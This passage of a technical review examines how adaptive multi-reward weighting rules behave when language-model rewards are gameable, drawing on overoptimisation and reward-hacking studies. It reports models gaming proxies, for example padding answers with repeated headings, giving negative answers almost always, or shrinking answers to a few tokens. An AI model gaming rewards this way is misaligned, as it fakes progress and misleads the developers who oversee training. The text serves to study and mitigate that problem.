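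The large gaps in some language-model experiments are evidence against this view. AMRP reached 60.72 on mathematics, while the only unequal fixed ratio that Yuan and colleagues tried, 2 : 1 : 1 in favour of accuracy, reached 45.92. But that ratio was mild. In the earlier example of guessing under a token limit, a full attempt is worthwhile only if a large enough share of tries finish in time. The 2 : 1 : 1 ratio lowers the required share from 72% to 58%, and 10 : 1 : 1 would lower it to 27%. A stronger fixed ratio might therefore have avoided much of the collapse, or it might have failed, as every secondary weight from 0.1 to 0.5 did in Li and colleagues' sweep with the smaller model.

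Results from supervised learning may also transfer poorly because a language model in reinforcement learning produces its own training data. Bad weights in the first thousand steps can lead the model to keep producing short guesses and training on them, whereas labelled examples stay the same whatever the weights. A rule that changes the weights early could prevent this, but so could a fixed weight that is high enough from the start.

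Gameable scores can also mislead developers who tune fixed weights, because they have to decide which run was best. Yuan and colleagues' run with equal weights collapsed but still beat AMRP on the average of the three scores, so developers who tuned on that average would have chosen it. Developers tuning fixed weights do have an advantage, because they can judge a few finished runs by a slower, more reliable measure, while an adaptive rule needs a score throughout training.

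### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison gives both methods the same tuning budget, which must cover the adaptive rule's own settings. If random variation between runs is roughly normal, the best of 12 runs will on average be about 1.1 standard deviations better than the best of two, even if the methods are equally good. All 12 of AMRP's settings beat the two fixed ratios, so luck does not explain its lead, but testing a wider range of fixed ratios might have narrowed it. Retraining with AMRP's weights fixed at their average, as Chen and colleagues did with GradNorm's, would help show how much of the gain comes from finding good weights and how much from changing them during training.

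The optimiser and the length of training also have to match. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, switching from Adam to a newer optimiser, Muon, took one multi-task method from 25% worse than separate networks to 4% better. *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (2026) cites evidence that Muon's lead in short runs disappears in longer ones.

A run trained on the primary objective alone shows how much the other rewards hurt performance. Without that run, a method that only harms the model less than equal weights do can appear to improve it. Li and colleagues included such a run, but Yuan and colleagues did not.

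Finally, the measure that decides the comparison must not be used in training or in choosing the settings. Even with true labels, Xin and colleagues' fixed weights had an error of 8.73% on the CelebA images used for tuning and 9.23% on the test images. With a learned reward, an exploit can make this gap much larger. The developers also have to say beforehand how much each objective counts. In the French and Chinese tests, GradNorm beat another method, MGDA, when both languages counted equally, but lost to it when French counted for 90%.

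## What each rule does when a reward gain is false

The four views differ most when a reward rises while the true objective stays flat or falls. A rule that misjudges progress mostly wastes effort when the labels are true, but with a gameable reward it can shift weight in response to progress that never happened.

### Early measurements of false gains

Collecting human ratings throughout training is too expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters, instead of people, to define what counted as a good response. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses with the gold model and used up to 90,000 of them to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model, usually one with 1.2 billion parameters, against each proxy and scored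 the results with the gold model.

The experiments used reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling. Best-of-n sampling leaves the language model unchanged, draws n responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the response chosen from 10 was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The response chosen from 100 was a sentence about tornadoes, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Scores for a single question are erratic, and with 30,000 responses the gold score was back up to 0.55. But averaged over many questions, the gold score rises, peaks and then falls as n grows.

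Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and the original, so that d measures how far the outputs have moved. The gold score R, counted from zero at the start, follows these curves:

- Best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α reflects the early gain and β how strongly over-optimisation erodes it. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n sampling and at d = exp(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. It falls back to zero at twice the peak distance for best-of-n sampling and at about 2.7 times the peak distance for reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted results up to n = 60,000.

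Larger proxies had a smaller β and reached better gold scores. More training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies hardly did better than chance. The size of the language model mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter model gained less from optimisation than the 1.2-billion-parameter one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance.

After the gold score peaks and starts to fall, the proxy score keeps rising, eventually in rough proportion to d. A weighting rule that uses only the proxy score would therefore count the steps after the peak as further progress.

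A gap between the two scores does not always mean that a gain is false. Suppose the proxy equals the true reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. Choosing responses with high proxy scores then partly selects for lucky noise, and the expected true gain is the proxy gain multiplied by

Var(true reward) / (Var(true reward) + Var(noise))

If the two variances are equal, half of any proxy gain is real, so the true reward still rises with the proxy. Gao and colleagues attribute the true reward's eventual fall mainly to responses unlike those the proxy was trained on.

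Liu and colleagues, in their survey of reinforcement learning from human feedback, explain why a reward model that is accurate on held-out comparisons can still produce false gains. Optimisation pushes the policy towards responses that the reward model overrates, and these may be rare or absent in those comparisons. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as the sum of true reward, bias and noise. It defines reward hacking as optimisation that increases the bias while the true reward fails to rise, so a gain that is only overstated, with some rise in true reward, does not count.

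### Measurements on newer models

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the curve found for reinforcement learning also fits methods that learn directly from preference comparisons, with no separate reward model. It used GPT-4's preferences as the gold measure.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the original design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and Qwen3 proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold score each proxy could reach. That peak grew in line with √(log M), which rises by only 40% over the whole range. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted almost as well, so the exact formula is uncertain, but M and √M fitted much worse.

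Aouad and colleagues also derive a ceiling on the true gain from a simplified model with normally distributed rewards:

gain ≤ σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the spread of true rewards, K is the KL divergence allowed, and p is the share of all possible responses that suit a given prompt. Once K passes roughly log(pM), further optimisation mainly increases the risk of exploiting the proxy. Two reward models trained on different amounts of data can therefore tolerate different amounts of optimisation, and these amounts cannot be determined from the models' scores alone. Aouad and colleagues tested this by selecting and reweighting sampled responses, without training the language model.

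In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained language models with rewards based on rubrics, which are lists of criteria written for each prompt. A judge model, GPT-4o-mini, decided whether a response met each criterion, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met. Every 20 training steps, a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded responses to separate test questions against the full rubrics.

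On medical questions, the stronger judge's score for Qwen3-8B peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score on the same responses climbed to 72%. The gap between the judges widened from 29 to 44 percentage points. Yang and colleagues argue that a fixed bias in either judge would shift its scores by a constant, so it could not make one judge's scores fall while the other's rise. They acknowledge that the stronger judge's errors might change as the model changes.

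The pattern held at all three model sizes. The "late" columns average steps 400 to 600.

| Model | Medical: peak | Medical: late | Science: peak | Science: late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 27.9% | 23.2% | 63.2% | 41.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 19.8% | 16.3% | 50.3% | 34.4% |

Taking the best of many noisy checkpoints exaggerates the peaks a little, which matters for the medical declines of 3 to 5 points, but the science declines of 16 to 22 points are too large to explain this way. Late in the science run, every response from the 8B model reached the length limit. Late responses were largely repeated headings and placeholder lists that met criteria about structure but added little content.

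### One false gain under each rule

Suppose a helpfulness reward rises from 0.4 to 0.9 while true helpfulness falls from 0.4 to 0.3. Over the same period, a factuality reward rises from 0.40 to 0.45, and that gain is real. Both rewards range from 0 to 1, and each loss is one minus the reward.

The helpfulness loss falls from 0.6 to 0.1, a ratio of 0.17, and the factuality loss falls from 0.60 to 0.55, a ratio of 0.92. The second ratio is 5.5 times the first, so with α = 1.5, GradNorm sets factuality's target gradient norm at 5.5^1.5, or about 12.9, times helpfulness's. If the helpfulness loss were computed from true helpfulness instead, it would have risen from 0.6 to 0.7, a ratio of 1.17, and GradNorm would set helpfulness's target at about 1.4 times factuality's.

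The next table shows the same calculation for the other two rules and for a rule that weights each objective by its latest gain, as some curriculum methods do. The calculation treats the two scores as consecutive measurements.

| Rule | Favoured using the rewards | Favoured using true helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| GradNorm, α = 1.5 | Factuality, 12.9 times the target gradient norm | Helpfulness, 1.4 times |
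| Dynamic weight averaging, T = 2 | Factuality, 1.5 times the weight | Helpfulness, 1.1 times |
| Uncertainty weighting | Helpfulness, 5.5 times the weight | Factuality, 1.3 times |
| Weight proportional to latest gain | Helpfulness, 10 times the weight | Factuality only |

The false gain reverses which reward each rule favours. The reversal is worst for the two fast-favouring rules, which put most of their weight on the reward the model is gaming. Uncertainty weighting gives the exploited reward more weight as the exploit improves. If the helpfulness score reached 0.99 with factuality still at 0.45, helpfulness would get 55 times factuality's weight.

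For GradNorm, the reversal is less clearly a mistake. True helpfulness has fallen, so the objective needs attention, but this training run can act on helpfulness only through a reward that now rises as true helpfulness falls. More weight on that reward would probably lower true helpfulness further. GradNorm responds to a false gain, but it shifts weight away from the reward that is causing the harm. At a helpfulness score of 0.99, factuality's target would be about 400 times that of helpfulness.

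### How weights and gains feed back on each other

Those figures are for a single adjustment. In training, the new weights affect the next gains, which in turn affect the weights. The following model only illustrates that loop. In it, each reward's gain in a round equals its weight multiplied by its ease. One reward is four times as easy as the other, and both start with the same weight.

The easy reward gains four times as much as the other in the first round. If each new weight is proportional to the last gain, the easy reward gets four times the weight in the second round and gains 16 times as much. The ratio of its weight to the other's goes 1, 4, 16, 64, so by the fourth round it has more than 98% of the total.

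If each new weight is inversely proportional to the last gain, the easy reward's relative weight drops from 1 to one quarter after the first round. Both rewards then gain equally, so the rule restores equal weights and the cycle repeats. Damping the rule, by moving only halfway to the new ratio each round, stops this oscillation. The easy reward's relative weight then goes from 1 to 0.63, 0.51 and 0.50, where it settles at half the other reward's weight.

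Even then the easy reward gains twice as fast as the hard one, because it is four times as easy and has half the weight. In general, if one reward is E times as easy as the other, this rule's weights settle at a ratio of 1 to √E, and the easy reward gains √E times as fast. Dynamic weight averaging with T = 2 corrects even less, because neither reward can get more than 1.65 times the other's weight while both losses are positive and falling. A reward four times as easy would still gain at least 2.4 times as fast.

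With weights that add up to 1, the gains per round are:

| Weights | Easy reward's gain | Hard reward's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| Slow-favouring, after settling | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| Fast-favouring, fourth round | 3.94 | 0.02 |

If the easy reward's gains are false and the hard reward's are real, the slow-favouring rule improves on equal weights. It cuts the false gain by a third and raises the real one by a third. If the hard reward's gains are the false ones, the rule cuts the real gain by a third and raises the false one by a third. The weights are the same in both cases because they depend only on the size of the gains.

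The disagreement over slow-favouring rules is therefore partly about which rewards developers are likely to have. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the easier reward was always the one that pulled the model away from the real task. But among Ba and colleagues' image reward models, CLIP was both the least valid and the hardest to raise. A slow-favouring rule would have tended to shift weight from HPS, which was easy to raise and caused damage first, to CLIP, which caused damage later.

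The model omits several things that matter in practice. Rewards with a maximum become harder to raise as they approach it, which would eventually make a gain-based rule shift weight away from the easy reward. Improving one reward can also help or hurt another. Lu and colleagues' gradient-based rule moved weight away from conciseness even though the system being trained mastered it early, so a rule that appears to favour fast-improving rewards need not keep adding weight to them. GradNorm also differs from the model because it compares each loss with its starting value and changes the weights in small steps.

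### Errors and benefits of slow-favouring rules

A slow-favouring rule can treat a gamed objective as finished. In Yang and colleagues' medical run, the 8B model's average training reward late in the run was 98.0%, which leaves a loss of only 0.02, while the stronger judge's score on the test questions was falling. A slow-favouring rule balancing that reward against others would shift effort to the others. Under dynamic weight averaging, a gamed reward would regain its weight soon after its score levelled off, which is a bad reason to restore it.

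A rule that gives more weight to lagging rewards can also keep favoring a reward that is stuck. A reward may lag because the skill takes a long time to learn or because the model has already reached the best score it can earn honestly, and the scores look the same in both cases. Chen and colleagues, who developed GradNorm, saw face classifiers draw more weight even after they had stopped improving. Those classifiers were trained on true labels, so the extra weight was only wasted. If the reward is gameable, the extra weight can lead the model to an exploit.

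With a pass/fail reward, extra weight has no effect until some response earns the reward by chance. In Li and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-1.7B gave a negative final answer in 0.7% of responses before training. Some of those answers may have been correct. At that rate, about one in 18 groups of eight responses would contain a negative answer. After training with equal weights on correctness and negative answers, the model gave a negative final answer in 99.9% of responses.

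Li and colleagues used fixed weights in that run, but the result suggests what could happen when an adaptive rule has been raising the weight on a stuck reward. The first exploit would come when the weight was already high. The rule would lower the weight only after the score had risen, and smoothing would delay the cut further. AMRP's running average, for example, takes seven batches to reflect half of a sudden jump.

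A learned reward model gives graded scores, so the model being trained can usually change in some way that raises the score, and extra weight on the reward immediately pushes it in that direction. If the true objective has already peaked, the extra weight makes it decline faster.

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that gradient norms and reward-model accuracy are correlated, and that steering training toward flatter regions, where gradients are small, helps keep the reward accurate. This is a further reason to be cautious about raising gradient norms, as GradNorm does when it sets a larger target norm for a lagging reward. The comparison with GradNorm is loose because multiplying a gradient by a larger weight does not in itself move the model to a region where the reward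 is less accurate.

A slow-favouring rule helps mainly by reducing pressure on a reward whose score is already high, including one that the model is gaming. Gao and colleagues added a penalty for moving away from the original model and found that the gold score still depended only on how far the model had moved. The penalty acted like stopping training early, although they warn that this result may depend on their settings. A falling weight could similarly keep a model from moving far past the point where the gold score peaks.

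But reducing the weight does not repair damage. In the helpfulness example, true helpfulness stays at 0.3 unless the factuality reward improves it. The reduction also has to come early and be large enough. Lower fixed weights only delayed the collapse of Li and colleagues' smaller model, and GRPO's standardisation can cancel a small weight.

### Tests on gameable rewards

No published experiment seems to apply GradNorm, uncertainty weighting or dynamic weight averaging to rewards known to be gameable and also measure the true objective separately, though a limited search may have missed one. The predictions above therefore come from the formulas and from experiments with other rules.

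Two different methods have similar names, which can make evidence about one seem more relevant to the other than it is. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) discusses "uncertainty-weighted optimization", which combines several reward models that score the same response and lowers the reward where they disagree, treating disagreement as a sign of uncertainty. Kendall and colleagues' uncertainty weighting raises an objective's weight as its loss falls. If several reward models disagreed about an exploit, the first method would penalise it, while the second could give it more weight.

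AMRP has the most favourable results of the slow-favouring rules, but in its clearest success the lagging reward was valid, and its tests on open-ended requests used the training reward model as the judge. Li and colleagues report less encouraging results for Ba and colleagues' Pareto-guided balancing method, which they adapted from image generation to language-model rewards and ran in their four mathematics settings. With the brevity reward, answers shrank to 9 tokens on both models. With the reward for negative answers, at least 99.9% of final answers were negative. Models trained this way solved between 3% and 20% of the problems, far fewer than models trained on correctness alone.

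Yang and colleagues ran the experiment closest to a direct test. A rubric reward is a weighted sum of many small rewards, some easier to game than others, so adjusting the weights of its criteria raises the same problem on a smaller scale. Yang and colleagues tried POW3R, an existing method that, like DVAO, gives more weight to criteria on which the responses to a prompt differ more. A criterion therefore gets the most weight when the model is midway through learning to satisfy it, whether the model is really improving or using a shortcut.

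On medical questions with the 8B model, POW3R finished slightly below ordinary training. The stronger judge gave it an average score of 27.0% over steps 400 to 600, compared with 28.2% for ordinary training. The training judge also wrongly accepted more criteria (42.2% against 40.4%). The best checkpoints scored almost the same, at 31.0% and 31.2%, so POW3R fell behind mainly after the peak. Yang and colleagues suggest that POW3R concentrates training on the criteria that the model is learning to game.

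That explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. The 1.2-point difference is between single runs, and Yang and colleagues used POW3R's default settings. POW3R lost at every matched checkpoint, but checkpoints from one run are not independent. POW3R is also not consistently slow-favouring or fast-favouring, so we can infer little from its result about how GradNorm would have done.

Yang and colleagues got better results from weights that ignore progress. Their method, Rubric Dropout, removes a random subset of criteria from the reward at each step, removing the same subset for every response to a prompt. Removing about half the criteria raised the 8B model's late score from 28.2% to 30.1% on medical questions and from 50.4% to 57.4% on science. The model's peak scores were similar to those of ordinary training on medical questions and slightly higher on science.

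Dropping each criterion with probability f multiplies a response's expected advantage (before GRPO standardises the rewards) by 1 − f and adds random variation. The variation is largest when the advantage depends on a single criterion. Suppose two responses each have an advantage of 1, one from a single criterion and the other from ten criteria worth 0.1 each. With f = 0.5, both expected advantages are 0.5, but the standard deviation is 0.50 for the first and 0.16 for the second. Training therefore reinforces a broad improvement more steadily than a shortcut that satisfies only one criterion.

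Yang and colleagues offer this mechanism only as an intuition, and they ran each condition once. Dropout is less effective when several criteria repeat the same requirement, because the remaining copies still reward the shortcut. Grouping similar criteria and dropping them together further improved the stronger judge's scores at every model size.

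## Whether an independent measure of progress makes adaptive weights safe

Every rule discussed so far sets its weights from the same rewards that training optimises. Basing the weights instead on a measure that training does not optimise, such as human ratings, does not always make them safe. In the earlier helpfulness example, GradNorm would put more weight on the reward that was causing the decline if it were given the true scores.

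A weighting rule needs both the true score and the proxy reward, because a low true score can call for either more weight or less. If the proxy reward is also low, the objective may need more weight. But if the proxy reward is high, it has stopped tracking quality, and more weight will probably do harm.

### Stopping each reward at a threshold

Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, used an independent measure of quality to decide how far to push each reward. They trained GPT-2, a small early language model, to continue everyday conversations. One reward, METEOR, measured how closely a reply matched the wording of a reference reply. The other, intent, used a classifier to check whether the reply had the same purpose as the reference, such as asking a question. The independent measure averaged six other metrics, three for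 overlap with the reference and three for the variety and length of the text. They chose these metrics to detect over-optimisation, and did not claim that the metrics model human preferences.

Moskovitz and colleagues first found each reward's proxy point, the score beyond which the reward stops tracking quality. They trained models on each reward alone, with five random seeds, and measured quality during training. For both rewards, quality rose, peaked and then fell. But the two rewards are correlated, so the best stopping point for one depends on the other. The team therefore fitted a surface that predicts quality from both scores and used its highest point, at 0.23 for METEOR and 0.48 for intent.

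They then trained a new model to reach those scores while staying as close as possible to the original model. Each reward gets a Lagrange multiplier, an adjustable weight that enforces a constraint. In simplified form, the update is

μᵢ ← μᵢ + η(θᵢ − vᵢ)

where vᵢ is the reward's current average, θᵢ is its threshold and η is a step size. Suppose intent jumps from 0.30 to 0.44. Its multiplier still rises, because 0.44 is below the threshold of 0.48. If intent then stays at 0.50, its multiplier falls at every update, although the score has stopped improving. GradNorm and dynamic weight averaging would respond to the size of the jump, but here only the distance from the threshold matters. Progress on the other reward has no direct effect either.

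Moskovitz and colleagues pass each multiplier through a function that limits the resulting weight. In one version the weights run from 0 to 1, so a reward above its threshold gradually loses influence. In another they run from −1 to 1, so training can push an excessive score back down. The remaining weight goes to staying close to the original model. If two rewards both have multipliers of 2, the first version gives each reward a weight of 0.88 and closeness a weight of 0.24. If both multipliers fall to −2, each reward's weight falls to 0.12 and the weight on closeness rises to 1.76.

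Both versions produced higher quality than fixed weights, and the version with negative weights did slightly better by the end. The comparison was reasonably fair, since the fixed weights were the best found in 10 runs, the same number used to find the thresholds. The constrained method also held up better than fixed weights when training lasted three times as long. A third version, which maximised the rewards while keeping them below their thresholds, did less well. Moskovitz and colleagues attribute this to unstable training, in which the multipliers and scores can swing back and forth.

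The results depended on accurate thresholds. Setting them 10% too low made quality improve faster at first but plateau at a lower level, and setting them 10% too high let over-optimisation return. Thresholds found for each reward separately did worse than those that allowed for the correlation between the rewards. A developer with a new pair of rewards would therefore need to measure quality well enough to place each threshold within a few hundredths of a point.

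Finding the thresholds this way takes ten preliminary runs. Moskovitz and colleagues also searched for them within a single run using the Nelder-Mead method, which tries several pairs of thresholds and moves toward those with the best measured quality. This got strong results in 256,000 training steps, compared with about 1.4 million for ten preliminary runs and a final one. They caution that the workable range of thresholds was small, so the search may have started near a good answer. They also acknowledge that all their methods need some access to the true objective.

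The ten-run version uses the independent measure only to set the thresholds. During the new run, the multipliers respond only to the proxy scores. This assumes that a given score reflects the same quality however the model reached it, which is reasonable if the new run resembles the runs used to set the thresholds. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) applies the method to a single learned reward model and reads the threshold off a plot of that model's score against a gold model's.

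### Can the thresholds explain the later collapse?

The constrained method that collapsed in Li and colleagues' mathematics experiments was adapted from this one. It cut the secondary weight to zero soon after more than half the responses received the secondary reward.

A badly placed threshold could explain much of the failure with the reward for negative answers. About 5% of the problems had a negative answer, so if half of a model's answers are negative, at least 45% of all its answers are wrong. A threshold based on measured quality would probably have been far lower.

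The threshold is a weaker explanation for the failure with brevity. With TAG, which credits brevity only when the answer is correct, about 55% of the smaller model's responses were under 200 tokens (16% correct and 39% wrong), yet the model solved 45.3% of problems within four attempts. With the constrained method, it solved 14.0%, and its answers averaged 9 tokens. More than half the responses can therefore be short without accuracy collapsing. Accuracy depends on which responses become short, and a threshold on the average brevity score does not control that.

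Li and colleagues' adaptation also applied its weights at a different stage. Moskovitz and colleagues calculate a separate advantage for each reward and then weight the advantages, so a small weight has a small effect. The adaptation combines the weighted rewards first, and GRPO then standardises the total, which cancels a small weight in any group with no correct answer. A secondary reward whose weight was falling could therefore keep nearly its full effect on hard problems until the weight reached zero, which may have been too late. Rerunning the experiment with lower thresholds, and separately with weighted advantages, would show how much each difference contributed.

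### Disagreement among reward models

Disagreement among several reward models that score the same objective may also be a sign of false gains. If a model has learned to exploit a quirk of one reward model, the others may not share it, so their scores should rise less.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested this idea with groups of five reward models, known as ensembles. The five had the same training data and settings but different random seeds. A gold model with 7 billion parameters provided the preference labels and judged the results, much as in the experiments of Gao and colleagues. In half the tests, Coste and colleagues flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human annotators. They combined the five scores in three ways:

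- Take the average.
- Take the lowest score.
- Take the average and subtract λ times the variance, where λ sets the size of the penalty for disagreement.

Suppose four models score a response at 1 and a fifth, flawed model scores it at 4. All five score a second response at 1.2. The first response ranks higher on the average score (1.6 to 1.2). The second ranks higher on the lowest score (1.2 to 1) and on the average with a variance penalty of λ = 0.5 (1.2 to 0.88).

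With best-of-n sampling and reward models of 44 million parameters, ensembles improved the final gold score over a single reward model by about 30% when the labels were clean and by 70% to 75% when they were noisy. Using the ensemble's lowest score or a variance penalty led to no over-optimisation with up to 12,500 responses per prompt, but using the plain average led to some when labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the two cautious methods reduced over-optimisation, but prevented it only when combined with a small penalty for moving away from the original model. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large to prevent over-optimisation, which noticeably lowered performance.

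Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found a limit to this protection. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, then trained five reward models from each using different seeds, giving 25 reward models per task and size. Reward models with different pretraining disagreed more than those that shared it. When two models with different pretraining scored the same 16 responses, they gave the top score to different ones more than half the time on two of the three tasks, although all the reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary test data.

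More varied ensembles also gave better results. On summaries of Reddit posts, responses chosen by a single reward model beat the original model's 85.3% of the time when scored by a larger evaluator. The rate rose to 87.3% with an ensemble whose members shared the same pretraining, and to 90% with one whose members were pretrained differently.

Even the most varied ensembles fail to prevent some exploits. After training for helpfulness, about half the responses contained lists, compared with about 8% in the preference data. Training on summary quality doubled the length of the summaries and the amount of copied text. Training for factual consistency made summaries shorter and removed numbers. The reward models all scored these changes as improvements, so disagreement between their scores could not reveal the exploits. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training moved the responses far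 from the reward models' training data, into regions where the models all made the same error.

Adding more reward models to an ensemble cannot remove an error they all share. If each model's error has a shared part with variance s and an independent part with variance v, the average of k models has error variance s + v/k. With s = v = 1, going from one model to five lowers the variance from 2 to 1.2, but adding more models can never bring it below 1. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that optimising a proxy close enough to the true reward also improves the true reward, and derives how fast an ensemble's average converges. The practical difficulty is ensuring that the models' errors are independent enough to average out.

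Using evaluators from different model families does not guarantee this. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a Qwen model on the average judgement of four evaluators from the Qwen, Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose and then fell while the average judgement kept rising. This setup had fewer safeguards than Coste and colleagues' best methods, because it did not penalise disagreement between evaluators and one of the four was the model being trained.

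Other later work has tried to reduce the compute that ensembles need. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews reward models that share most of one network, ensembles built from small add-on modules, averages of several models' parameters, and designs that send each input to specialised parts of a network. Ensemble members that share a network may also share its errors, so the designs that need the least compute could give the weakest warnings.

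These methods all change the score of each response, not the weight of an objective. A weighting rule could use the same information by reducing an objective's weight when its reward models begin to disagree. Feeding the lowest score into GradNorm would be risky, because disagreement would make the objective appear to lag and GradNorm would then raise the objective's target.

### How precise a held-out check can be

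Developers can also pause training occasionally and have people, or a reliable automatic checker, judge responses to prompts kept out of training. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends held-out human judgements because a high reward-model score is not sufficient evidence of quality. These checks can reveal errors that all the reward models share, but they may be too imprecise to guide frequent weight changes.

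If a fraction p of n independent judgements are passes, the standard error of the measured pass rate is √(p(1 − p)/n). With 400 judgements and a pass rate near 50%, it is 2.5 percentage points. A weighting rule depends on the change in pass rate between two checks. Both measurements have error, so the standard error of the change is about 1.4 times as large.

| Judgements per check | Standard error of one check | Standard error of the change |
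|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.0 points | 7.1 points |
| 400 | 2.5 points | 3.5 points |
| 1,600 | 1.25 points | 1.8 points |
| 20,000 | 0.35 points | 0.5 points |

With 400 judgements per check, a change has to be about 7 points before it is unlikely to be due to chance. Detecting a 1-point change with the same confidence takes 20,000 judgements per check for each objective. Dynamic weight averaging updates its weights every epoch and GradNorm updates them every step, so the true change between updates will usually be well below 1 point.

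Reusing the same prompts reduces the noise, because it removes the effect of drawing easier or harder ones. But if only 10% of the prompts change between pass and fail, in roughly equal numbers each way, 400 judgements give a standard error of about 1.6 points for the change, which is still too large to detect a 1-point change reliably.

Annotator errors make the problem worse. Coste and colleagues put typical agreement between annotators at 60% to 75%. If a quarter of pass/fail judgements are wrong at random, a true change of 4 points appears as only 2, and detecting it takes four times as many judgements. Liu and colleagues point out that feedback varies between annotators, so replacing some of them between checks could change the score even if the model stays the same.

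In Yang and colleagues' rubric experiments, the largest model had a late decline of 3 points on medical questions. If the scores were pass rates, two checks of 400 judgements each could easily miss that decline, because it is smaller than one standard error of the change. The 17-point drop on science questions is about five standard errors. A modest check can therefore catch a serious decline if it is run soon enough. In Yuan and colleagues' run with equal weights, accuracy collapsed within five training steps, so a check every hundred steps could have come too late.

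Noise affects some weighting rules more than others. Suppose an objective's true pass rate is 50% at two successive checks, but sampling error makes it appear to fall by 3.5 points. Its loss then appears to rise from 0.50 to 0.535. Dynamic weight averaging with T = 2 would increase its weight by less than 4% relative to an objective whose loss did not change. A rule that weights objectives by their latest gain could give it no weight. Averaging several checks would make such a rule's weights more stable but delay its response to a real decline. With 400 judgements, developers are better off using the check to stop a run or return to an earlier checkpoint than using it to adjust the weights continually.

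### When the check becomes a target

Using the same check repeatedly makes it less independent. Suppose a developer tries 20 equally good sets of weights and keeps the one with the highest score on 400 judgements. If their sampling errors are independent, the winner's score will on average be about 1.9 standard errors too high, or nearly 5 points. With 100 sets, the overestimate is about 6 points. An adaptive rule selects in a similar way during training when it keeps changes that seem to raise the check's score. Searching for thresholds within a single run has the same problem, because the quality measure that guides the search cannot also be an independent test of the result.

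Fresh prompts and new judgements correct the overestimate due to chance, but they don't correct a bias in the check itself. If human judges prefer long answers, a rule that follows their ratings will give more weight to whichever reward makes answers longer. The choice of judge can also matter. Eisenstein and colleagues measured less reward hacking with their main evaluator, which was trained on the same preference data as the reward models, than with a separate language model that had not used those data.

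This kind of exploitation should happen more slowly than it would if the model were trained directly on the check, because a rule that adjusts three weights can change only the balance among three rewards. Direct training can reinforce any detail of a response that raises the score. The risk grows with the number of weights and adjustments. Developers can limit it by keeping a second set of prompts, ideally with different judges, that never affects the weights or the choice of checkpoint.

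### An experiment to settle the question

A decisive experiment would vary ease and exploitability separately and keep a true score that training never optimises. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* offers a starting point, since it adds chosen biases to a judge and tracks a clean reward alongside the biased one. Biases toward particular wording and toward self-praise produced hacking on both of its datasets, but two other settings produced none, possibly because the model rarely showed the behaviour the judge favoured. An experimenter therefore has to control how often the untrained model produces the exploitable behaviour, as well as whether an exploit exists.

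One simple design uses two requirements that a program can check exactly. The experimenter makes one requirement easy, so that the untrained model meets it in 40% of responses, and the other hard, at 10%. A valid reward pays 1 when the response meets its requirement. An exploitable reward also pays 1 for any response containing a certain phrase, but the true score counts every such response as a failure. The phrase should be equally common in the untrained model's responses for both rewards. This gives four conditions:

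| Condition | Easy reward | Hard reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | Valid | Valid |
| B | Exploitable | Valid |
| C | Valid | Exploitable |
| D | Exploitable | Exploitable |

The experimenter would run GradNorm, uncertainty weighting, dynamic weight averaging and a rule based on the latest gain in every condition. Each rule would have three versions, which set the weights from the proxy scores, the true scores, and an estimate of the true scores from 400 responses. Every version would update the model using the proxy rewards, so that only the information used to set the weights differs. Each loss would be one minus the score, so that all losses have a common zero, and the weights would multiply standardised advantages, so that GRPO could not cancel them. With five random seeds, this would take 240 runs. The comparisons would be fixed weights with the same tuning budget, a gate that gives one requirement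 priority, and training on each reward alone.

Conditions B and C would show whether a rule responds to ease or exploitability. If it gives the easy reward more weight in both, it responds to ease, and its safety depends on which reward is exploitable. It responds to exploitability if the larger weight switches rewards when the exploit does.

Comparing runs that use proxy scores with runs that use true scores would show whether bad measurements are the main problem. The rule based on the latest gain should do much better with true scores, because it would stop favouring a reward whose gains are false. GradNorm might do worse with true scores in conditions B and C, because it would keep raising the target for the objective that the exploit is damaging. The runs with 400-response estimates would show how much of any benefit remains at a level of precision that is practical for developers.
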